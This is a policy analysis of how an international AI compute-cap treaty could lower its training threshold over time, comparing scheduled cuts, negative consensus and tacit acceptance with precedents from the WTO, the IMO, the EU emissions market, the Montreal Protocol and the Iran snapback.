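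The sequester failed as a threat because it was not bad enough compared with the likely compromise. Many Republicans disliked the defence cuts but disliked higher taxes more. Many Democrats preferred the cuts to a deal that reduced social programmes without raising taxes, and the law exempted Social Security and Medicaid. In the model's terms, the penalty lay inside the gridlock interval. The penalty was also more than a year away when the committee failed, and Congress could soften it later. Two governments that know they can suspend a harsh reversion at the last moment may also wait until then.

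The sequester did at least reduce the deficit, because government departments could carry out the cuts. A compute treaty's penalty might be unenforceable. One H100 running at full speed performs 10^20 operations in about 28 hours, so a cap at that level would outlaw training runs that a student could complete on a single rented chip over a weekend. Inspectors could not detect most of them. B would know this when A threatened to let the talks fail, and a penalty that nobody expects to be enforced gives neither party much reason to compromise.

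### Opting in and opting out

Default rules may influence governments in a way that the bargaining models leave out. A rational government should care about the terms of a commitment, not whether it has to opt in or opt out. Galbraith (2013) tested this in *Treaty Options*, using clauses that let states vary their commitments within a treaty. Some treaties let states opt in to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes, while others include that jurisdiction and let states opt out, which is practically the same legal choice.

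Hyvarinen reports in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* that Galbraith found 80% of states kept the court's jurisdiction when they had to opt out, while only a small percentage accepted it when they had to opt in. Only the Netherlands had accepted it under the UN climate convention, which has an opt-in clause. Galbraith also found that states usually join separate optional protocols to human rights treaties at much higher rates than they use opt-in clauses in the treaties themselves. She attributes the pattern to biases that psychologists have found in individuals, including a preference for whatever is presented as the status quo.

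If the same held for compute thresholds, a lower cap that bound every party except those that objected would bind more parties than one that each had to accept. But drafters may choose opt-out clauses for treaties whose members already support the court. Hyvarinen reports that the pattern remains strong after accounting for other possible factors, but that the findings may not all carry over to climate negotiations.

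The stakes also differ. Accepting a court's jurisdiction imposes no burden until someone brings a case, whereas a lower cap immediately stops particular companies from training particular models. The United States and China would hardly overlook such a change. Opt-out rules are more likely to affect the many smaller parties that have no large developers and no officials who follow the subject.

### Parties that can leave

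A state can leave a treaty, whereas an Oregon voter who lost a referendum still had to pay the tax. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive, and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft lets a party withdraw after twelve months' notice. When exit is possible, the outcome of failed talks no longer depends only on the default rule, because a party that finds the default bad enough can choose to have no treaty.

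This can remove most of the advantage that a harsh default seems to give. Suppose that in year four A's ideal cap is 21 and B's is 23, and that B regards the end of the treaty as no worse than a cap 1.5 away from its ideal. B would leave rather than accept the reversion to 20, which is 3 away. B will therefore reject any cap below 21.5, so A can no longer get the deal at 21.

The effect is larger if B makes the proposal. A knows that failure now means the end of the treaty rather than a cap of 20. If A fears an unrestricted race more than a cap 2 away from its ideal, it will accept 23, B's ideal, instead of the 22 that the harsh default seemed to guarantee. The outcome is then the same as under a frozen number. The more a party fears the treaty's collapse, the less leverage a strict default gives it over a partner that doesn't fear collapse. Parties do leave treaties, as Japan did with the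 whaling convention in 2019.

A ban on withdrawal would not restore the default's force. Helfer argues that widespread violations become more likely when a treaty burdens its members more than it benefits them, and that flexible terms let states adjust their commitments instead. A long notice period may do better, since the strict default would apply while the departing party waited, and the others could keep negotiating. If B had to give twelve months' notice and obeyed the treaty in the meantime, it would be bound by the cap of 20 for a year before it could leave.

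The models omit other tools that treaty negotiators can use. Romer and Rosenthal expressly set aside logrolling, in which one side gives way on one issue in return for gains on another. Two governments inside a gridlock interval could still agree to lower a cap if A offered B something outside the treaty, such as access to advanced chips. That would let them escape a bad default, but the better the default suits B, the more A would have to offer.

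## Automatic lowering on a schedule unless a vote stops it

Drafters who expect training methods to improve can write cuts to the compute cap into the treaty. The cap then falls on fixed dates unless the parties vote to stop a cut. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a *TIME* article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked governments to cap training compute and lower the cap over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. He gave no starting value, rate of reduction or voting rule.

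Later drafters shared the aim but required a decision for each cut. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, proposes that an international research body update the cap. MIRI's drafts give that power to an Executive Council. Under either proposal, the cap stays the same if the body fails to act.

### What the clause has to settle

A simple version of the clause, with every term open to bargaining, might set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and lower it to a third of its previous value every 1 January until it reaches a floor of 10^22. Any party could request a vote on the next cut up to 60 days before it takes effect. The Executive Council could cancel that cut by consensus, but the following one would go ahead as planned.

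The starting value matters less than with a fixed cap. At this rate, a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the highest that Koopmanschap and Barten found, would fall to 10^24 in 6.3 years. A government that wants a loose cap now and one that wants a tight cap eventually could both sign a treaty with this schedule. However, any models trained in the meantime would still exist.

With yearly steps, the cap still loosens between cuts as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the largest run allowed in December has three times the effective compute of the largest allowed in January. Cutting the cap by a factor of 1.7 every six months would nearly halve that variation, but would give opponents twice as many cuts to contest. The clause must also specify which cap applies to runs that are under way when the cap changes. If it is the cap on the starting date, developers will hurry to start large runs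 in December.

The majority needed to halt the schedule determines which side a deadlock favours. If halting requires consensus, a single party can keep the schedule going, but if it requires only a simple majority, just over half the voting parties can stop it. Under a simple majority rule, eight members of the fifteen-member Council in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft could cancel every cut if all members voted.

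The clause must also specify what happens after a vote stops a cut. Suppose the Council cancels the cut due after two years, when the cap is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the schedule then resumes, the cap falls to 1.1 × 10^23 a year later and stays at three times the planned level from then on. Under a catch-up rule, the cap instead falls to 3.7 × 10^22 that year, its planned value for year three. If the vote ends the schedule, the cap stays at 3.3 × 10^23 until the parties agree on another number. A party that favours tightening can accept a delay more easily under the catch-up rule, because the delay does not raise the cap in later years.

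### Why deadlock favours the schedule

Under the later MIRI draft, a proposed change fails if the Council's two members disagree. If the cap is fixed, the member that wants a loose cap can block any cut. If the cap falls on a schedule, the member that wants a tight cap can block any halt to the cuts. Parties that cannot agree to lower the cap probably cannot agree to stop lowering it either. Drafters could therefore reverse the effect of deadlock by adopting a schedule, without changing the voting rule.

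A schedule helps only when the parties disagree. If companies in the United States and China persuaded both governments to loosen the cap, the Council could cancel each cut by consensus.

A schedule can also tighten too much. Suppose the treaty's research restrictions work and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, while the cap falls by a factor of 3. After five years, the largest lawful run would have 1/32 of the effective compute the parties originally allowed. Either Council member could refuse to correct this, and the other might leave the treaty. A government that foresees this will demand a higher starting value, a slower rate or an easier halting vote before it signs.

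### Setting the rate

If the cap starts at T0 and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

T(t) = T0/r^t

If the schedule divides an initial cap of T0 by r each year and methods improve by a factor of g a year, the effective compute at the cap after t years is T0 × (g/r)^t. The cap keeps its original effect only if r equals g, and published estimates of g differ widely.

**A rate fixed in advance** is the simplest option. The parties agree on r once, and later cuts require no measurement. But any error in r compounds. With r = 3 and g = 10, the effective compute at the cap would grow about 410-fold in five years, compared with 100,000-fold under a frozen cap.

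The right value of r may also depend on the cap itself, since a tight cap could slow research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what share of past innovations developers could have made under various limits on their compute, and found that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But on current trends, the median innovation that uses a non-negligible amount of compute would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so a cap near that level might have some effect. The study's limits apply to all of a developer's computation in a given period, so a treaty that caps only individual runs would leave more room for experiments.

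**A rate indexed to measured efficiency** would follow g as it changes. Ho and colleagues combined benchmark scores into a single capability scale and checked their estimate of algorithmic progress by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. A technical body could repeat this exercise every year and set r to the result. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) also favours using capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, but rejects them as the threshold itself because no set of tests can cover every risk.

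Under the MIRI draft, the index could seriously understate progress. Supervised runs may use only approved techniques, so the models that inspectors see would show little progress even if secret projects were advancing quickly. Indexing would also bring the veto back, because Scher and colleagues let either Council member veto the technical body's decisions. If each cut depended on the body's finding about g, a member could stop the cut by vetoing the finding.

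**A fixed rate with periodic corrections** would avoid much of this. The cap falls by a set factor r every year, and every few years the parties compare r with the best estimate of g. If n years have passed since the last correction, they multiply the cap by (r/g)^n. Suppose r was 3 for three years while g was actually 5. The cap would then be 4.6 times too high, and the correction would divide it by 4.6. If the parties could not agree on g, the cap would become less accurate but keep falling at the old rate, so this option is more robust to deadlock than indexing.

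### When the cap reaches sixteen chips

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, so the time sixteen chips need to reach the cap roughly measures how well inspectors can enforce it. MIRI gives 730 days for 10^24 FLOP, and with r = 3 that time shrinks along with the cap.

| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 730 days |
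| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 243 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

MIRI thinks a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might detect it. A 27-day run would be much easier to hide, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot monitor clusters of this size reliably. These figures assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, every run in the table would take two and a half times as long, but because the cap falls threefold a year, this would delay the problem by only ten months. Developers might also link several small clusters. The MIRI draft forbids this, but Barnett lists better distributed training methods among the developments that could defeat a compute threshold.

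Under the formula, the cap falls to the draft's trigger of 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years. At that point, no run is both lawful and subject to supervision. If the cap keeps falling and the trigger does not, the treaty prohibits some runs that nobody has to report. After five years, for example, a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would be illegal but would not have to be reported in advance.

The parties could lower the trigger too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that as efficiency improves, monitoring has to cover more compute, or start out broad, to detect training to a given level of capability. But if the trigger stayed at a hundredth of the cap, it would be 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP after four years, which a single H100 can perform in a day and a half. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident, and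 the lower trigger would catch many of them.

Lowering the trigger would not help with developers who fail to report. Inspectors would also need to monitor smaller clusters, which Barnett says would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The cluster size limit would also have to fall threefold a year to keep the time needed to reach the cap at 730 days. At that rate, it would fall from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible by the time one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

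A floor stops the schedule before the cap becomes too low to enforce. If the parties wanted an unmonitored cluster to need at least 90 days at full speed to reach the cap, they would set the floor at about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the schedule would get there in under two years. After that the cap would stay fixed, and its effect would drift again. The schedule therefore gives the parties a few years at most, in which they would have to improve monitoring or make the research restrictions work.

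### A falling cap on emissions

The EU Emissions Trading System has lowered its emissions cap on a schedule since 2013. It limits greenhouse gases from power plants, factories and some transport by capping the number of allowances issued, each of which permits one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The cap was about 2.08 billion allowances in 2013, and EU law then reduced it each year by 1.74% of a fixed base amount, or about 38 million allowances. The rate rose to 2.2% in 2021, and a 2023 reform raised it to 4.3% for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028. The reform also made one-off cuts of 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026.

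The 2023 law sets no end date for the annual reductions. To stop them, the European Commission must propose a change, and both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments must approve it. If they fail to agree, the cap continues to fall. The rate of reduction is fixed between periodic corrections, and the corrections up to 2023 raised it.

The cap fell on schedule after 2013, but for several years it constrained very little. Emissions had dropped in the recession after 2008, and companies had built up a surplus of about two billion allowances. In 2013 the price of an allowance was often below €5. The Commission proposed postponing the sale of 900 million allowances. Parliament rejected the proposal in April 2013, by 334 votes to 315, and accepted an amended version in July. The annual cuts took effect without a vote, but this correction needed one and nearly failed.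 If a compute threshold were scheduled to fall too slowly, correcting the schedule could also require a vote that might fail.

Lawmakers also loosened the schedule without abandoning it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU agreed to raise €20 billion for its energy transition, partly by auctioning allowances earlier than planned, which would leave fewer to auction later. A compute treaty could not offset a temporary relaxation with tighter limits later, because a model trained during the relaxation would still exist when the cap came down again.

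A compute cap with r = 3 also falls much faster than the EU's emissions cap ever has, losing 67% of its value in the first year. The EU has courts that can enforce its schedule against member states and companies, which a treaty between rival powers would probably lack.

### Exemptions from a phase-out

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, is closer to a compute treaty because sovereign states have to agree on exemptions. It required developed countries to cut production and consumption of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, to 25% below 1991 levels in 1999, 50% below in 2001 and 70% below in 2003. From 2005 the limit was zero, except for amounts that the parties agreed were necessary for critical uses. To qualify, a country had to show that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that losing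 the chemical would cause significant market disruption.

Without an agreement on exemptions, the limit would be zero, so the countries that wanted exemptions had a strong reason to keep negotiating. The parties failed to agree on the amounts for 2005 when they met in Nairobi in November 2003. They then called the first extraordinary meeting in the Protocol's history, in Montreal in March 2004, and settled most of the amounts there.

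The exemptions were also large. For 2005 the United States received exemptions for about 9,550 tonnes, or 37% of its 1991 baseline. About 7,660 tonnes of this could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The new supply alone was 30% of the baseline, the same as the general limit for 2004, so the final step to zero made little difference to the United States in its first year.

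But the exemptions lasted only a year at a time, and American growers had to justify each new request. The approved amount fell almost every year, to about 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year for which the United States received an exemption. Similarly, developed countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons by 1996, but essential-use exemptions let manufacturers keep using them in asthma inhalers while developing replacements.

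The phase-out of methyl bromide never covered its use to treat traded goods for pests in quarantine or before shipment. Countries may still use it this way without asking the other parties for approval, and worldwide use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Alternatives may be harder to find for quarantine, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that exemptions shrink faster when users must keep applying for them.

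The MIRI draft allows its technical body to grant exemptions without an expiry date. Requiring annual renewal would be an easy improvement. Even then, these exemptions would be riskier than those for methyl bromide, where the damage depends on how many tonnes are used. A single exempt training run could produce a dangerous model, and Barnett doubts that a government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

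### The disputed return of sanctions on Iran

UN Security Council Resolution 2231 allowed a veto to restore sanctions on Iran. The resolution, adopted in 2015 to endorse the Iran nuclear deal, lifted earlier UN sanctions but included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. A state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

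Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. Neither proposal got the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed. According to Guinee360's *Nucléaire iranien* (2026), the European governments, the United States and the UN Secretariat considered the sanctions restored on 27 September.

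Russia and China say that the sanctions never returned, because the European notice was legally invalid and all restrictions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran adds, in Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*, that the three European states had broken their own commitments and so had no standing to use the procedure. An earlier attempt had already failed over standing. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, claimed to have triggered the snapback. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored.

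The European claim has had much more support, but the dispute has weakened enforcement. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports eleven votes in favour and two abstentions. Diplomats say the two countries had earlier rejected eight candidates for the panel. The committee that supervises the sanctions cannot do any work. It has no chair, because Council members have not agreed on who should lead their committees. Britain's ambassador maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member.

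Council members can at least discuss the matter because, as Infobae's *Rusia y China desafían la validez de las sanciones a Irán* (2026) explains, no permanent member can veto a vote on the agenda. At the latest meeting, on 27 October 2026, Russia and China again voted against the agenda and lost eleven to two. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency asked Iran at the meeting for access to its declared nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that his inspectors cannot verify. More than a year after the snapback, the permanent members still disagree about whether the sanctions exist.

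A compute schedule would avoid some of these problems. Its cuts would depend on the calendar, so nobody could argue that the wrong party had triggered them. An indexed rate would lose part of that advantage, because a government could challenge the measurement behind each cut. Drafters should also say that the latest cap stays in force if the schedule ends, to prevent the kind of argument Russia and China base on the expiry of Resolution 2231.

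A government that could not stop a cut could still obstruct its enforcement. Under the later MIRI draft, the Council adopts the technical body's budget and appoints its head by consensus, so a government could block either and leave nobody with the money or authority to enforce the lower cap. To prevent this, the treaty could keep the previous budget and the current head in place until the Council agrees on new ones.

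## Adoption unless parties object: negative consensus and tacit acceptance

A schedule fixes the compute cap years in advance. Drafters who prefer to choose each new value on current evidence, without letting a single government block it, can make adoption the default. Under negative consensus, a proposal takes effect unless every party agrees to reject it. Under tacit acceptance, which is milder, an amendment adopted by a treaty body binds the parties unless a stated share of them object by a deadline.

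Among the draft AI treaties, the later MIRI text comes closest to adoption unless parties object, but a single objection is enough to veto a change made by the technical body.

### Automatic adoption at the World Trade Organization

The best-known form of negative consensus comes from trade law. When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of three or five experts hears the case and writes a report. The report has no legal force until the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, adopts it. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, this body normally decides by consensus. Four articles reverse the rule:

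- Under Article 6.1, the body must set up a panel by the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, unless it decides by consensus not to.
- Under Article 16.4, it must adopt a panel's report within 60 days of circulation, unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus against adoption.
- Under Article 17.14, it must adopt a report on an appeal unless the members decide by consensus against it within 30 days, and both sides must accept the result unconditionally.
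- Under Article 22.6, if the loser still does not comply, the body must let the winner retaliate, for example by raising tariffs, unless the members decide by consensus to refuse.

The losing government can object in writing and argue against the report at the meeting. But rejection needs the consent of everyone present, including the government that won, which has no reason to agree. WTO members have never rejected a report this way.

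### Blocking before 1995

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, every step of a dispute required ordinary consensus, so the accused government could veto the appointment of a panel, the adoption of its ruling and any sanctions (Hudec 1999, *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*). According to *Arrested Norm Development*, the European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that it might seem illogical to let a party to a dispute veto the ruling.

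Governments used the veto less than one might expect. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) traces all 207 complaints filed from 1948 to 1989. Member governments decided on a panel's ruling in 63 cases and upheld it in 58. They never acted on another 17 rulings, usually because the two sides had settled. In 60 of the 67 successful complaints with known results, the losing government removed or partly corrected the disputed measure, though in eight of these it acted for unrelated reasons.

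These figures cannot include governments that expected a veto and so never complained. The study does count nine valid complaints as failures because the complainants gave up, believing the GATT would not respond effectively.

Blocking later became more common. In *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, Chang (2007) models a surge in blocking in the 1980s and relates a government's incentive to block a ruling to how legally controversial the ruling is. Raghavan (1993) reported that the GATT was receiving more disputes and resolving fewer, and that losing parties often held up adoption. In Hudec's provisional data for 1990 to 1995, 12 of the last 29 panel rulings were not adopted, including six of the last nine.

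Hudec attributes the final surge in vetoes to timing. By the end of 1990, governments had already agreed on the automatic procedure that began in 1995. Before that agreement, a government that used its veto damaged a system it might need later. Once a replacement was on its way, governments had less reason to hold back. If a compute treaty started with consensus and switched to negative consensus after a few years, blocking might likewise peak just before the switch.

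Governments probably also held back from objecting because a country that lost one trade case might bring the next. Under a compute treaty, the government with the most ambitious AI companies would probably resist cuts to the threshold at every review, so it would gain little from a general habit of letting proposals through.

### A cap that applies unless everyone rejects it

The WTO procedure could be adapted to a compute threshold as follows:

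1. Once a year, the treaty's technical body publishes a proposed cap with its method and data.
2. The parties have 60 days to ask questions and file written objections.
3. The Executive Council meets and adopts the proposal unless every member votes to reject it.
4. The new cap applies 90 days later to any training run that has not yet started.

In the two-member Council of the later MIRI draft, the United States and China could stop a new cap only by acting together. The earlier example of parties A and B, with caps written as exponents, shows how much the technical body would gain. Over four years, A's ideal cap falls from 23 to 21 and B's from 25 to 23, while the actual cap stays at 24.

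| Year | A accepts | B accepts | Can pass under consensus | Can pass under negative consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 to 24 | 24 to 26 | only 24 | 22 to 26 |
| 4 | 18 to 24 | 22 to 24 | 22 to 24 | 18 to 24 |

A proposal needs support from both parties under consensus, but from only one under negative consensus. In year zero, the technical body has no choice of threshold under consensus, but it can choose any value in a ten-thousandfold range under negative consensus. In year four, negative consensus could let it set the threshold as low as 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in 17 minutes, because A finds that no worse than a cap a thousand times too loose.

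Whether negative consensus tightens or loosens the cap depends on who writes the proposal. In year zero, a proposal of 22 would pass with A's support, and a proposal of 26 would pass with B's. The parties would therefore have good reason to fight over who runs the technical body.

### Trade rulings and new caps

A WTO panel applies law that governments have already accepted, and Articles 3.2 and 19.2 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules forbid it to add to or diminish their obligations. A new compute cap, by contrast, changes every party's obligations at once.

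Losing a trade case also has limited consequences. A government that does not comply faces retaliation, but Article 22.4 caps this at the level of harm the government has caused. In effect, it can keep a measure it cares about if it accepts the retaliation. A compute treaty could hardly offer the same choice, because tariffs would not make up for the harm from a dangerous model.

WTO members withheld automatic adoption from the most open-ended kind of complaint, in which a government objects to a "situation" that harms it even if no other government has broken a rule or taken a particular measure. Under Article 26.2, the automatic procedure for these complaints stops once the panel has circulated its report. Adoption then follows a 1989 decision that kept ordinary consensus. A dispute over whether AI progress has made a cap too loose looks more like one of these complaints than an ordinary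 trade case.

Even panels that apply existing law have met resistance. In its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body*, the US trade representative's office accuses WTO adjudicators of trying to "make law" when they should be resolving a particular dispute. Such complaints contributed to the US refusal to approve new members of the WTO's Appellate Body, which left it unable to hear appeals. A technical body that set caps would be making law openly, so a dissatisfied government would have a stronger case against it.

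A bad decision could also be hard to reverse. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that consensus favours the status quo, which can leave WTO members unable to pass new rules when they disagree with a panel's interpretation. Similarly, if a cap passed with only one party's support, that party could block any later attempt by the others to correct it. They would then have to wait for the technical body to propose a better value.

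### Limits on the proposer

Drafters can reduce these risks by restricting what the technical body may propose. They should also make it the only body that can propose a value. Two trade rulings can both take effect because each settles a separate dispute, but only one cap can apply at a time. If any party could make a proposal, Party A might propose 22 and Party B 26. Neither would vote to reject its own number, so both would pass. For the same reason, the technical body should make only one proposal at each review.

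A maximum step would narrow the range. If a new cap could differ from the old one by no more than a factor of three, the technical body in the example could choose only between about 23.5 and 24.5 in the first year. The treaty would also have to limit how often the body could propose changes, since twelve monthly cuts of that size would divide the cap by more than 500,000. But too small a maximum step would keep the cap from matching algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, the effective compute at the cap would still grow 3.3-fold a year even if the cap were cut threefold each year.

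The parties could also agree on a method for calculating caps before they sign and require the technical body to publish its calculation. A government could then challenge a figure that did not follow from the method. If Chang is right that controversial rulings invite more blocking, a published method might also make new caps easier to accept. But estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, so the choice of method would be controversial too.

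Another option is to use negative consensus only for cuts and require ordinary consensus for increases. One supporter could then help lower the cap but not raise it. B would probably demand something in return, such as a smaller maximum step.

### Tacit acceptance and its blocking shares

Several treaties use milder versions, in which fewer objections are enough to block a change. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, turned to tacit acceptance after explicit acceptance had failed. Under explicit acceptance, an amendment takes effect only when enough governments formally accept it, and the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) required two thirds of its parties to do so. The IMO adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force. Slow paperwork was a large part of the problem,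 and the number of acceptances needed rose as more countries joined the convention.

The 1974 version of SOLAS began treating silence as acceptance of most technical amendments. The IMO's pollution convention, MARPOL, has a similar rule for its annexes. The table compares this approach with the WTO's rule, Article 90 of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, and the procedure for technical changes to the annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

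| Rule | Earlier decision by governments | Objections that stop the change | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel reports | None | Every member present, including the winner | 60 days |
| Chicago Convention, Article 90 | Two-thirds vote of the aviation agency's Council | A majority of member states | At least 3 months |
| MARPOL annexes | Two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting | One third of the parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | At least 10 months |
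| Chemical Weapons Convention annexes | Recommendation by the Executive Council | One party, which sends the proposal to the full Conference | 90 days |

Except at the WTO, a body of governments must support the change before silence can count in its favour. Tacit acceptance is therefore less threatening than negative consensus, but it cannot help if that body is deadlocked.

The effect of a blocking share depends on how many parties a treaty has. If a compute treaty had only two parties, one objection would exceed a third, so the MARPOL rule would give each party a veto. Article 90 would amount to negative consensus, because a majority of two parties is both of them. With 60 parties, the MARPOL rule would require 20 objections, and neither the United States nor China could block a new cap alone. To reassure them, drafters might adapt the tonnage test and let parties with half of the world's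 AI chips block a change. The United States probably has more than half by itself, so it would regain its veto while China would not.

Drafters must also decide whether a change binds the parties that objected to it. Under MARPOL it does not, but parties must treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own, so a shipping company gains little by registering in a country that has opted out. A compute treaty has no equivalent of the ports where every ship must eventually stop. A company can offer a model over the internet from wherever it trained it, and export controls on chips matter only to countries that need to import them. A cut in the cap should bind every party or none, because a major power would be unlikely to keep to the lower cap if its rival could escape it by objecting.

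The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a single objector permanently block a proposal. If a party objects within 90 days, the proposal goes to the Conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. Without that vote, an objector could block the proposal again at the Conference, and the silence procedure would only delay the deadlock by three months. In 2019, objections to adding the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of chemicals sent the matter to the Conference, which agreed on the additions by consensus that November.

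### The IMO Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's current dispute over shipping emissions shows how opponents can respond to tacit acceptance. The proposed Net-Zero Framework would amend MARPOL's Annex VI to set gradually stricter limits on the greenhouse gas intensity of marine fuel and charge ships that exceed them. The IMO's environment committee approved the text in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, but formal adoption required a second vote with a two-thirds majority. The objection period and a further six months would follow. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) gives the total as 16 months.

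The second vote did not take place. At a special session in October 2025, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework. The adjournment needed only a simple majority, and wavering governments could vote for it without rejecting the framework.

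In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework and never resume the adjourned session, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Wants IMO to Scrap Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At its spring meeting the committee kept the text under consideration but invited governments to propose amendments. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) put the number of supporters at 55 to 59. Even 59 votes would have made a two-thirds majority only if at most 29 parties voted against.

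A working group met in late November and failed to agree on a text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites a University College London summary, which found that most of the states that spoke still backed the original design. The American delegation repeated that the framework had no viable path to adoption or entry into force. Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026) reports that the United States was willing to accept rules from 2029 if they included no carbon tax or central fund, and that its threat of countermeasures still stood.

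The committee then met from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Il Nautilus' *Regole globali sul carbonio nel trasporto marittimo* (2026) reports that on the first day delegates unanimously accepted the chair's proposal to spend the whole week negotiating. This used up the day set aside for the adoption vote and, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), pushed any adoption into 2027. Substantive changes to the text would delay adoption further, because governments must circulate them for six months beforehand. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) adds that the IMO's secretary-general wanted to avoid another divisive vote, and a rule that lets a majority overrule objectors does not help much if the organisation is reluctant to use it.

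Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that the deal emerging by 3 December would move the expected start of the rules from 2027 to 2029 and reopen the fuel targets. The deal still depended on the committee approving its report the next day. Delegates had also postponed until then the decision on whether to reschedule or cancel the adjourned session.

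Opponents had good reasons to fight before adoption, when delay kept the old rules in place and governments could still bargain over the wording. After adoption, delay would have helped the amendment, because blocking it would have required formal objections by the deadline from about 36 of Annex VI's roughly 108 parties, or from parties with half of the world's tonnage. Liberia and Panama, which both opposed the framework, register about 30% of that tonnage. The 21 governments that abstained in October 2025 would have helped the amendment by not objecting.

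The United States has also challenged the use of tacit acceptance. *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior American transport official warned that the IMO's future was in danger if it adopted decisions without "explicit acceptance". MARPOL already allows the committee to require explicit acceptance when it adopts an annex amendment. The amendment then needs formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, so opponents who lost the adoption vote could still block it if enough governments did nothing.

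A compute treaty could remove that option by fixing the acceptance rule in its main text. Negative consensus would also remove the adoption vote, but opponents could then try to stop the technical body from making a proposal. Under the later MIRI draft, either Council member could do so by refusing to agree on the body's head. At the WTO, if the two sides to a dispute cannot agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to appoint them. A compute treaty could likewise have an outside official appoint the body's head after a deadline, provided the parties agreed on that official before signing.

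## The WTO Appellate Body: how one consensus rule stopped the machinery

The WTO's founders made the adoption of trade rulings automatic but left the appointment of appeal judges to ordinary consensus. From 2017 the United States used the consensus rule to keep seats on the Appellate Body empty. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals, so any government that loses a case can block the ruling's adoption by appealing.

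### How the rules fitted together

The Appellate Body reviews panel reports on points of law. It has seven seats. According to the WTO's *Appellate Body*, the Dispute Settlement Body appoints members for four-year terms, renewable once. Three members hear each appeal.

Automatic adoption depends on the Appellate Body because Article 16.4 of the WTO's dispute rules bars governments from considering a panel report for adoption until any appeal is complete. Article 17.5 gives the Appellate Body at most 90 days, so the drafters seem to have assumed that every appeal would end, and neither article covers what happens if the Appellate Body cannot hear one.

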